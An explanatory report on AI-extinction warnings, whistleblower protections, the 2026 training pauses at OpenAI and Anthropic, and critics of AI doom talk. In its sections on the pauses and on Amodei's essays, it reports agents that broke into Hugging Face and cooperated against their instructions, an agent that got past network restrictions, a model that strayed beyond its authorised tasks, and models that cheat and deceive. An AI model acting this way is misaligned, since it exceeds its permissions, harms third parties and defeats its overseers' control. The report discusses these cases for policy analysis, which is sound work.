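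In Europe a whistleblower has to report a breach of the law to be protected, but this is less of an obstacle because the AI Act regulates some of the dangers directly. It requires the developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including loss of control, so a developer that ignores such a risk may be breaking the law. Since November 2025 the EU's AI Office has accepted anonymous reports through an encrypted channel. A researcher in San Francisco can probably use it, but she would struggle to enforce European protection against an American employer who dismissed her.

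Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that a package before Congress would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal ones. Staff could gain or lose protection, depending on what the federal laws contain.

None of the American rules in the table protects someone who takes her concerns to a newspaper or posts them on X. Coxon needed less protection because he had already resigned and was careful not to reveal company secrets.

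### Shares and the stock market

Staff usually lose their unvested shares if they resign or are fired, which gives them a reason to keep quiet even without an exit agreement. The pressure grows before a stock market listing, when an employee may be a few months away from owning shares she can soon sell. At Anthropic, new staff must stay six months before any of their stock vests.

A listing doesn't remove the pressure immediately. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. They won't forfeit vested shares by speaking, but until then they have reason to worry about the share price. Lawyers also commonly tell staff to avoid public comments around a listing, since careless statements can break securities rules.

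Staff who plan to give their money away feel this pressure too. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic matches employees' donations by up to three to one, and that the value of its giving depends on its share price. With the full match, shares worth $1 million would bring charities $4 million, and a 10% fall in the share price would reduce that by $400,000. One employee's warning is unlikely to cause such a fall at a company that listed at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The prospect of losing unvested shares is probably a stronger reason for silence, because that loss is certain and falls on the employee alone.

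Coxon left Anthropic too early to receive any of its stock, and told Mills that he no longer had anything "to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", but he kept his shares in OpenAI. This is why some reports praised him for giving up his equity while others mocked him for keeping it.

On 9 November, at Stanford, the political scientist Robert Reich asked Coxon why he hadn't given up his OpenAI stake. Coxon agreed that it was "blood money", but said, "I like money, bro." According to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*, he would have donated it if he had thought this would change anything. After people ridiculed him online, he changed his mind within days and promised the full value to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). He hasn't said how much the stake is worth or which organisations will receive the money. OpenAI isn't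 expected to list until 2027, so it may be some time before anyone can check whether he kept his promise.

### Visas

Many researchers at the American labs come from abroad and need an employer to sponsor their visas. A worker on an H-1B, the main visa for skilled staff, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. But under the federal bill, a dismissed employee could go to court only after giving the Labor Department 180 days to decide her complaint, and by then she might have been out of the United States for four months.

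An experienced AI researcher on a visa can usually find a new job quickly, so losing her job is less dangerous for her than for most visa holders. But her most likely employers are other labs, and she may wonder whether they want to hire someone who has publicly criticised her last employer. Nobody seems to have measured how often this worry keeps people silent.

### Fear of sounding alarmist

The Jerusalem Post reports that employees interviewed by Palisade in September 2026 said labs celebrate the people who build new models more than those who urge caution. This is easy to believe of any company that sells a product, because a launch brings revenue and has a team to congratulate, while a researcher who delays one causes visible trouble and nobody can point to the accident she prevented. Colleagues who build models might describe the culture differently.

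Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI policy researcher, said constant reorganisations at some labs make it even harder for employees to speak up. An employee who has spent months persuading her manager that a test is unsafe may get a new manager and have to start again.

People also worry about looking foolish, because extinction sounds like science fiction. Even Coxon told Mills that "the word doom is kind of silly". If everyone chooses calm words for this reason, each person may conclude that the others feel calm and become even more reluctant to speak. Schulman hoped that *Pacing the Frontier* would break this pattern by showing staff what their colleagues thought.

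About three quarters of the later letter's first signers gave their names, compared with seven of the 13 who signed the 2024 letter. Staff may have become less afraid, but the two letters are hard to compare because OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the later one. That November, employees spoke to Axios anonymously about something more damaging, models they thought were unsafe to release. Some feared that their leaders would put profit before safety, and IBTimes UK notes that the published account included no reply from executives to that particular charge.

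### The companies' case for secrecy

Companies have good reasons to keep some things secret. A rival that learned how a lab trains its models could save years of work, and a foreign government could use the same information to build a dangerous system with fewer safeguards. Publishing the details of how a model escaped a sandbox might help someone else's model do the same. An employee who sees only part of a project may also misunderstand it, and colleagues with more information could correct her before she alarms the public.

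These reasons justify confidentiality but not OpenAI's old ban on criticism, since someone can call a company reckless without revealing how its models work. The signers of the 2024 letter accepted that staff should protect trade secrets and avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. They disputed whether employees should have to keep a secret that bears on public safety after the company has ignored their concerns.

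The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 allows a person to disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. Employees whose concerns don't involve a violation can't rely on this exception.

### Do staff trust the internal channels?

SB 53 requires the largest developers to let covered employees report dangers anonymously inside the company. Developers must update those who report every month on the investigation and tell directors about the reports at least every quarter. A good internal channel could get a problem fixed faster than a newspaper story could, without revealing anything to competitors.

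There seem to be no published figures showing how many people use the labs' channels or what happens afterwards, so the evidence comes from individual cases, and those in which managers fix a problem promptly are rarely reported. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about poor monitoring say it changed nothing, which would discourage their colleagues from trying the same thing.

Other staff lost their jobs after speaking up, for reasons that remain in dispute. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of OpenAI's superalignment team, sent the board a memo criticising the company's security, and OpenAI fired him in April 2024. He said the memo was a major reason, but OpenAI said his concerns had not led to his departure. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objection to a risky product launch. The company accused her of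 discriminating against a male employee, which she denies, and said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections.

Outsiders can't tell who is right in either case. Sayidali and her co-authors, who want stronger protection for whistleblowers, argue that this uncertainty is itself a warning to everyone still at the company. SB 53 gives covered employees some help. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

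Labs could publish how many reports they receive, how long they take to answer and how often they change something as a result. If nobody uses a reporting channel, the company may have few problems, or its staff may be afraid to use it. An anonymous survey asking employees whether they had ever kept a safety concern to themselves, and why, would help show which explanation is right.

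## How have companies and their allies responded?

No AI company paused when outsiders asked them to in 2023. Between August and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped or delayed some of their most advanced work, and their chief executives called for slower development. In the years between, investors, officials and some of the same executives fought the people warning about AI's dangers.

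### Early dismissal

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who then led AI research at the Chinese company Baidu, said in 2015 that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. He was objecting mainly to the timing, since it makes little sense to plan for a crowded Mars before anyone has landed there.

Yann LeCun signed the cautious open letter of 2015, but in 2023 he told the BBC that it was "preposterously ridiculous" to think AI might threaten humanity. He said that asking how to make superhuman AI safe was like asking someone in 1930 how to make a jet engine safe. Engineers did make jets very reliable, but they did it partly by studying crashes, and nobody would survive an extinction to study it.

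By then the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed the extinction statement. Altman had also told a Senate panel that the government should license the most powerful models. In July 2023 seven companies promised the White House that outside experts would test their models before release. The promises were voluntary, and none limited how fast a company could develop AI.

### The firing of Sam Altman

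On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Sutskever was one of the four directors behind the decision, and two others, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had links to effective altruism. A nonprofit still controlled OpenAI, so the directors' duty was to the nonprofit's mission rather than to investors. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft. Sutskever signed it too, and OpenAI agreed to take Altman back less than a week after the firing.

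Many people in Silicon Valley concluded, on thin evidence, that believers in doom had tried to wreck a successful company. A law firm reviewed Altman's firing for the new board, and OpenAI reported in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not worries about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, and it had already taken Altman back. But Toner, who had no reason to protect him, also described a loss of trust. She said that the directors had learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had misinformed them several times about the company's safety processes. On her account, safety was one of several subjects on which the board couldn't rely on him.

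OpenAI's directors had the legal power to remove Altman, but they couldn't keep him out once the staff were ready to leave together. The staff had a financial interest as well as loyalty, since many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion.

### "Doomers" and accelerationists

The backlash against AI safety had begun before the firing. On 16 October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which listed existential risk among the ideas he considered enemies of progress. He wrote that slowing AI would kill people whom AI could have saved, and he called this a form of murder.

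An online movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc, had been making similar arguments since 2022. Its name is a joke about effective altruism. Its best-known founder posted as "Beff Jezos" until Forbes identified him in December 2023 as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google. Verdon and his allies wanted technology and markets to develop as fast as possible, and thought control of AI by a few institutions was more dangerous than AI itself. They called their opponents "decels" or "doomers", words that many more people in the industry used after Altman's firing.

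Andreessen was counting lives much as effective altruists do. His conclusion follows if the risk of extinction is negligible, but not if a year's delay would cut that risk by a percentage point. So he and his opponents disagree mainly about the risk of extinction. The word "doomer" makes this hard to see, because it covers both Yudkowsky, who expects everyone to die, and a researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance of that and a 95% chance that things turn out better.

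### Money and Washington

The first big test of the executives' support for regulation came in 2024, when California legislators passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophes. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had compared the risk from AI to nuclear war in May 2023, but OpenAI and Google opposed the bill, as did Meta. The companies argued partly that rules of this kind should be federal. Anthropic said after amendments that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

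The Trump administration became openly hostile to AI safety concerns in 2025. President Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI in January, and in February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". That October David Sacks, an investor then advising Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulations that would benefit it.

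The industry also started spending on elections. Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns). It had raised more than $125 million by February 2026, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). Anthropic gave $20 million that month to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

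This money bought less than its donors presumably hoped. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a plan to stop states from regulating AI. That October, Transformer's *A deal not worth making* argued that people in AI safety were overestimating the super PACs, because there was little evidence that a similar committee for the cryptocurrency industry had swung any elections. Transformer also reported that OpenAI had sent subpoenas to more nonprofits than people had realised, so some of its critics faced legal demands as well as political opposition.

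### Promises the companies dropped

OpenAI's best-known safety promise lasted less than a year. In July 2023 it gave its new Superalignment team, led by Leike and Sutskever, a four-year deadline and promised it 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. That amount would become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI added more computing power. If the total tripled every year, for example, the pledge would be worth under 7% of it after one year and about 2% after two.

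People told Fortune in May 2024 that the team had not received even that much, and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI dissolved the team that month after both its leaders resigned, and moved the other members to different groups.

In February 2026 OpenAI also closed its Mission Alignment team, set up in 2024 to help make sure that AGI benefits everyone. This is weaker evidence of neglect, because the team had only six or seven people and OpenAI described their job as helping staff and the public understand its mission, which is different from working out how to control a model.

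Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told TIME that it wouldn't help anyone if the company stopped by itself while rivals pressed ahead.

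Kaplan gives the usual argument for having a careful company in the lead, and openly dropping a promise is at least more honest than quietly breaking it. But a promise to pause matters most when the company would lose its place in the race by pausing. Anthropic removed its promise just as its models were reaching the abilities that had made the promise seem necessary.

### What actually stopped in 2026

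Later that year both companies did more than their written policies seemed to require.

| Announced or reported | Company | What stopped | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release, for two weeks; its largest planned training run of this kind waited until 28 August | Safety and security after the Hugging Face break-in |
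| 31 August | Anthropic | Cybersecurity tests by outside groups, and the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks | Better alignment and security |
| About 25 September | OpenAI | Other training and testing of its most capable models, and their use with tools | An agent in training had got past network restrictions on 20 September |
| 28 September | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised tasks |
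| 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, from November until January | Protection against theft, and better alignment |

OpenAI set no end date for the September pause and said it would resume training when it was confident in additional safeguards. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company later said the pause had come at a "real competitive cost". Of these steps, the shelved release is the easiest for outsiders to believe, because they could see that the product was never released.

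Anthropic's delay is much harder to check. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that it will last at least six weeks and that no security incident caused it. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic used the time to move dozens of technical staff to safety and similar work, and that more than 100 others will follow. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that the company had fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller research projects continued, which will make up for some of the lost time.

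The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts. It also cites the papers for Anthropic's stock market listing, filed on 26 October, in which the company described the delay to investors as lasting "more than a month". The blogger accepts that something was delayed, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but objects that Anthropic later presented a disclosed business risk as leadership on safety, though the delay could be both.

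Both companies kept competing to develop AI. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei first called for a slowdown, and two more models on 9 November.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

In January 2026 Amodei published a 38-page essay warning that superhuman AI could do civilisation-level damage unless people intervened quickly and wisely, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). By 12 September he also wanted the companies to slow down. Amodei (2026) gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, the agents that broke into Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of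 hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

He still thought slowing down in 2023 would have been pointless. Studying alignment on the models of that time, he wrote, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This resembles Ng's point about Mars, applied to a later year. Now that models cheat and deceive in ways researchers can examine, he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He is probably right that extra time is more useful to researchers now. But earlier time could still have been useful, because laws, treaties and inspection methods also take years to prepare, and that work can start before dangerous models exist.

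Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would admit outside evaluators. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits with their governments' help. Finally, democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, Amodei set out what a law should contain:

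- Companies would assess the risks before training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before releasing it, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and the authorities could block dangerous ones.
- Evaluators would have nearly the same access as employees.
- Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation.
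- Models that reached certain levels of ability would have to meet matching safety standards, or the authorities could stop their training.

The waiting period is the most direct attempt so far to limit recursive self-improvement. If each big improvement has to wait 60 days before it can contribute to the next, there can be at most about six such steps a year, even if training takes no time, and a 90-day wait would allow four. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which would allow 26. That alone hardly limits the pace, but it gives researchers two weeks to study each model. Safety research is exempt, and Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic decides which research qualifies.

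Amodei still considers a complete pause impossible and undesirable. He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could develop AI safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz complains that Amodei never explains why he thinks Anthropic can do this, or how it would notice if it couldn't. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included every country. If Amodei would, his real objection is to pausing while other countries continue.

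### OpenAI's proposed limits

Altman agreed with Amodei's September essay and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. This was only a partial reversal. Das (2025), in *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI*, reported that OpenAI had already asked whether to slow development so that researchers could study self-improving systems, but had left the question open.

On 22 November Pachocki proposed that developers agree on a capability limit and stay within it until they could understand and monitor their models better. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that he didn't say where the first limit should be. He suggested basing it partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token, or piece of text.

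OpenAI measures this on a fixed sample of its own computer code. It reports the logarithm of perplexity, so a lower number means better prediction. According to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, they convert like this:

e^0.99 ≈ 2.7 and e^0.91 ≈ 2.5

GPT-3.5 was about as unsure of each next token as someone choosing between 2.7 equally likely options. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68, where the model would be choosing between about two options, but he doesn't know what those abilities would be.

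Perplexity is attractive as a limit because companies can't easily train a model to the test, as they can with an exam of a few hundred questions. But the scores depend on the text used, and each company uses its own. Training after pretraining can also make a model much more capable without changing the score. Pachocki acknowledges both problems and wants to combine perplexity with other measures. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's scores, because the code is private.

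Pachocki and Amodei also differ on why progress sped up. Amodei mostly credits AI's help with building AI, while Pachocki says OpenAI's acceleration in 2026 came mainly from long-term investment in research and computing power. If the same is true across the industry, a waiting period aimed at self-improvement would so far have slowed progress less than Amodei hopes. But Pachocki expects AI to start finding improvements to pretraining as soon as 2027.

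Altman and Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which appeared within hours of Amodei's second essay. They want to limit how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, even if it is perfectly aligned, because people might be unable to control something they can't understand. They would rather never build superintelligence than give up that control to build it. A year earlier, Brockman had helped pay for a campaign against AI regulation.

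According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the main difference between the two plans is who decides. OpenAI relies on an agreement between companies and doesn't say who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Amodei wants a law, and his plan is stronger because a company that expects its rivals to break an agreement has a reason to break it first.

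### The executives and officials who disagreed

Mark Zuckerberg implied on 15 September that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model because of safety and security concerns. Companies can hold back their own models without a treaty, but this works only if they notice the danger in time. Hugging Face learned what OpenAI's agents had done to it before OpenAI did.

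Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but he didn't expect research to slow. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. Withholding them would do little about models that are dangerous inside the company.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips that AI companies train on, considers the fears a distraction. Nvidia would lose a lot from a slowdown, which is a reason to examine his argument carefully but doesn't refute it. After Coxon's post, Sacks demanded a halt to Anthropic's stock market listing. The listing went ahead on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion.

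Governments were no keener. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold China back and protect an American monopoly. That reading has some basis, since Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from China while asking it to cooperate on safety.

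### The White House accord and the evaluators

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, a board oversight committee and outside auditors or evaluators. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist*, but no court can enforce it. Like the 2023 commitments, it doesn't limit the speed of development. It goes further than they did because outsiders would examine how a company works as well as the model it is about to sell.

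Anthropic was the first to show what this might mean in practice. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can object to publicly.

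Other evaluators get less favorable terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both initially sought much more control over what reviewers could say. Mowshowitz thinks the promise of employee-like access has been only partly kept, because real openness about trade secrets turned out to be expensive and annoying.

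Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't own its shares. This removes an obvious conflict of interest, but Anthropic still chooses the evaluators. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. But a bank can't choose or dismiss its supervisor, and the supervisor can give it orders, whereas an evaluator such as METR can embarrass Anthropic but can't stop a training run.

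### What did the warnings cause?

Security incidents and bad test results are the best-supported causes of the pauses. OpenAI's August pause came before Coxon resigned, so his post can't have caused it. Altman called the Hugging Face break-in the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it forced OpenAI to pause training, Axios reported. OpenAI gave similarly specific reasons in September. Companies choose which reasons to publish, but a company trying to look good wouldn't normally cite its own failures.

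It is harder to say why the executives started calling for a slowdown. The break-in can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic had asked for a global way to pause in June, a month before it happened. Amodei published his essay four days after Coxon's post, but he gives other reasons in it. The essay links to the July employee statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, and takes its name from it, so the staff supplied at least the slogan. They may also have helped persuade the executives, since several founders and chief scientists had signed the statement and could argue for it with the people who run the companies.

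The older warnings probably also shaped how people understood the incidents. A company that had never heard of misalignment might have treated the break-in as an ordinary security fault, fixed the sandbox and carried on. OpenAI brought in METR, whose staff had spent years preparing for such behaviour. METR described agents cooperating against their instructions. Nobody can test whether the warnings made the difference, because every leading American lab employs people who know the arguments. Comparing the labs doesn't help much, because the two that announced the clearest pauses, OpenAI and Anthropic, both had serious incidents and together supplied most of the signatures on the July statement.

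Commercial interest could push a company toward caution or away from it. A common limit would suit companies that are already ahead, and Alberto notes that OpenAI and Anthropic dominated the frontier when Amodei wrote. A reputation for caution also attracts staff. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practices drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then become more interested in the practices. But self-interest explains a call for everyone to slow down better than it explains a company delaying its own model. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning it announced the delay, which may mean that investors liked it, but Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day anyway.

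Public opinion gave the executives another reason to act. Democrats won sweeping victories in the midterm elections on 3 November, and new federal rules on AI became more likely. Companies that expect regulation can benefit from proposing their own version early. Also in November, Anthropic went public, and Axios reported that staff at both companies thought their newest models were unsafe. All of these events came before the two statements of 30 November, so the timing can't show which events influenced the statements.

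Musk's lawsuit revealed Altman's early emails about founding OpenAI. Similar internal records might help explain the decisions made in 2026, but none have come out.

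## Is the concern sincere, and do the critics have a case?

Few internal records from the AI companies are public, so critics often judge talk of extinction by who benefits from it. They say it sells AI, shields the leading companies from competition, distracts from present harms, carries a bad ideology and encourages violence. These charges could all be true even if no one is lying, because a researcher who sincerely fears that AI will kill everyone can still do any of these things by saying so.

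### Doom as a sales pitch

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, calls criticism "criti-hype" when it accepts a seller's exaggerated claims and turns them into warnings. For example, a critic who says that an app controls its users' minds has accepted the claims in the app's advertising. Vice introduced Vinsel on a podcast about AI doom by remarking that people say such things "when they're selling something".

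Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, apply a similar argument to AI in their book *The AI Con*. *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) quotes the book's claim that "doomers" and "boosters" are two sides of the same coin, because both believe AI is inevitable and will be autonomous and powerful. On this view, a story about machines that kill everyone flatters the people who build them, because it implies that only they can save us. Horgan's *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School* compares the leaders of AI companies to mobsters running a protection racket, who offer safety from a danger they create.

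As a sales pitch, warnings of extinction should work best on investors. Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who give these warnings are also telling people that their work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, also thinks the warnings advertise the technology's extraordinary power. Someone who believes AI could end the world probably also believes it could do most human work, which makes a valuation of $1.5 trillion easier to accept.

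But a company can advertise the power of its AI more safely by promising to cure cancer, which doesn't make politicians want to shut it down. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* points out that the warnings could lead to pauses in data centre construction just when the companies need growth to justify their valuations. "If it's a marketing attempt, it's a massive failure," the newsletter concludes. Even before Coxon's post, Axios described the labs as "in full panic" about the public's dislike of AI. Scientific American reporter Peter Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, says no public relations team would have approved Hubinger's reply to Coxon.

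Anthropic's listing went well anyway, so the warnings evidently didn't scare off many investors. But its success doesn't show that the warnings attracted any, because Anthropic's revenue was also growing fast.

Vinsel's idea is more useful as advice for people who repeat what the companies say. A campaigner who quotes a lab's description of its own unreleased model may be advertising for the lab, and should look for evidence that the lab doesn't control. Such evidence exists for the break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected the attack itself, and METR's investigation made OpenAI look worse than OpenAI's first account had.

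### Rules that suit the leaders

Andrew Ng told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that some large technology companies were creating fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models. He thought lobbyists were using this fear to argue for harmful laws. Regulation can help big companies because much of the cost of complying is fixed. If a law costs each company $10 million a year to follow, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue and 10% for one with $100 million.

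Some critics make the charge more broadly. A Scroll.in review of *The AI Con* says that a nearly religious faith in AI's power dominates debate and lets technology companies keep control of its development. Wang argues that terms such as "catastrophic risk" mainly serve particular commercial and political interests. In his example, such terms make American limits on chip sales to China look like safety policy, though worse relations with China might increase the danger.

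The claim that the leading companies want safety laws to crush small rivals doesn't fit well with California's AI bills or with how the industry has responded to regulation. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, which mainly covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The state's later law, SB 53, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. OpenAI's president and Andreessen's firm then paid for a campaign against AI regulation.

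The charge fits Anthropic better, since it has supported some of these laws and Amodei now wants the authorities to be able to block dangerous models. A revenue threshold also doesn't help everyone. A developer that gives its model away can't monitor how people use it, so a law that required monitoring could rule out the most capable open models and leave their closed competitors in business.

It is hard to prove why a company supports a law, but anyone can read the law to see whom it covers and what burdens it places on them. A rule that exempts small developers and makes the leading ones wait before using a new model to build its successor would do little to protect the leaders from competition, even if one of them proposed it.

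### Present harms

In their 2023 Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Bender and Hanna list wrongful arrests, growing surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography among the dangers of AI tools already on sale. They say these are the real threat, not an imagined end of humanity. That November, Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, made a similar point at a British summit on AI safety. She asked of a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, "is that not existential for her?"

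Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, gave the usual answer in a remark Silva quotes, saying that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". This is true, but a possible catastrophe doesn't remove the need to address harms that are certain, and the remark doesn't settle how to divide attention between the two.

Whether one concern really crowds out the other is partly a factual question. Silva's study of conference papers, from November 2026, offers some evidence about researchers. It compares 2,182 safety papers with 4,226 ethics papers by the methods and evidence that their abstracts mention:

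| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Safety researchers learn very little from the people who use AI or are harmed by it, but only about a tenth of the ethics papers study people either. The study also misses evidence that appears only in the body of a paper.

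The same data are evidence against the idea that fear of extinction has pushed ethics research aside. The number of ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, and their share of all accepted papers stayed between 5% and 7%. Most safety papers also don't deal directly with catastrophe. Only 28 are mainly about controlling models, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, while 72% are about interpreting models, attacking them to find weaknesses, or alignment training. Many people who do that work are presumably worried about extinction, but much of the work is ordinary engineering for chatbots.

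Silva has better evidence of neglect in the companies' own safety policies. Most specify what a company will do if a model could help make a biological weapon, but set no threshold for a model that treats Black users worse. Nvidia's and Cohere's are exceptions. A company could reply that laws against discrimination already exist, whereas nobody had written a law about losing control of a model. That explains why the policies began with catastrophe, but a company that already tests its models for catastrophic risks could also test them for discrimination.

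Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the charge that talk of catastrophe distracts the public from AI's present harms. They ran three survey experiments, published in 2025, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, and others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which still concerned them more.

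Those experiments measured people's opinions right after reading. Legislatures have limited time, and nobody seems to have measured whether the time politicians spend on extinction reduces the time they spend on present harms.

Some people in AI safety have the opposite fear. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the commentator Anton Leicht worries that a popular movement about jobs, children and data centres would stop making demands about extinction. He has some reason to worry, because in a 2025 poll the article cites, every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI.

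### Problems that both fields share

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes four ways the two communities deal with their disagreement. They can try to discredit each other, refuse to engage, politely share conferences without discussing their differences, or work together on common problems while admitting what they can't agree on. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend the last, and they searched the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers for suitable problems.

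One study found that ethics researchers focus on injustice and harms that have already happened, while safety researchers try to anticipate what more capable systems might do. It also found that both groups worry about opaque systems, results that nobody can reproduce, and weak governance. But these shared topics are fairly general, and two groups that both want transparency may want to see different things. The study also drew its ethics papers from only two conferences and left out blog posts.

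Silva gives a more specific example without presenting it as common ground. Several papers found that filters for toxic language, and training meant to make models better behaved, harm speakers of African American English. Ethics researchers see this as discrimination, and a safety researcher could also see a system that learned a crude substitute for what its developers wanted, as the boat in the racing game did. If developers can't teach a filter to tell an insult from a dialect, there is less reason to expect that they can teach a superintelligence what people value.

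### The TESCREAL argument

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued in a 2024 paper that the wish to build superintelligence and the fear of it come from the same set of beliefs. They call these beliefs TESCREAL, after transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Broadly, these movements aim to improve humanity through technology, spread intelligence through space, or reason more carefully about how to do the most good. According to Silva, Gebru and Torres see the movements as a second wave of eugenics, partly because the movements rely on the idea of intelligence that the first eugenicists used to rank people. The movements promise a utopia and warn of an apocalypse, and believers try to build superintelligence first because they fear the apocalypse.

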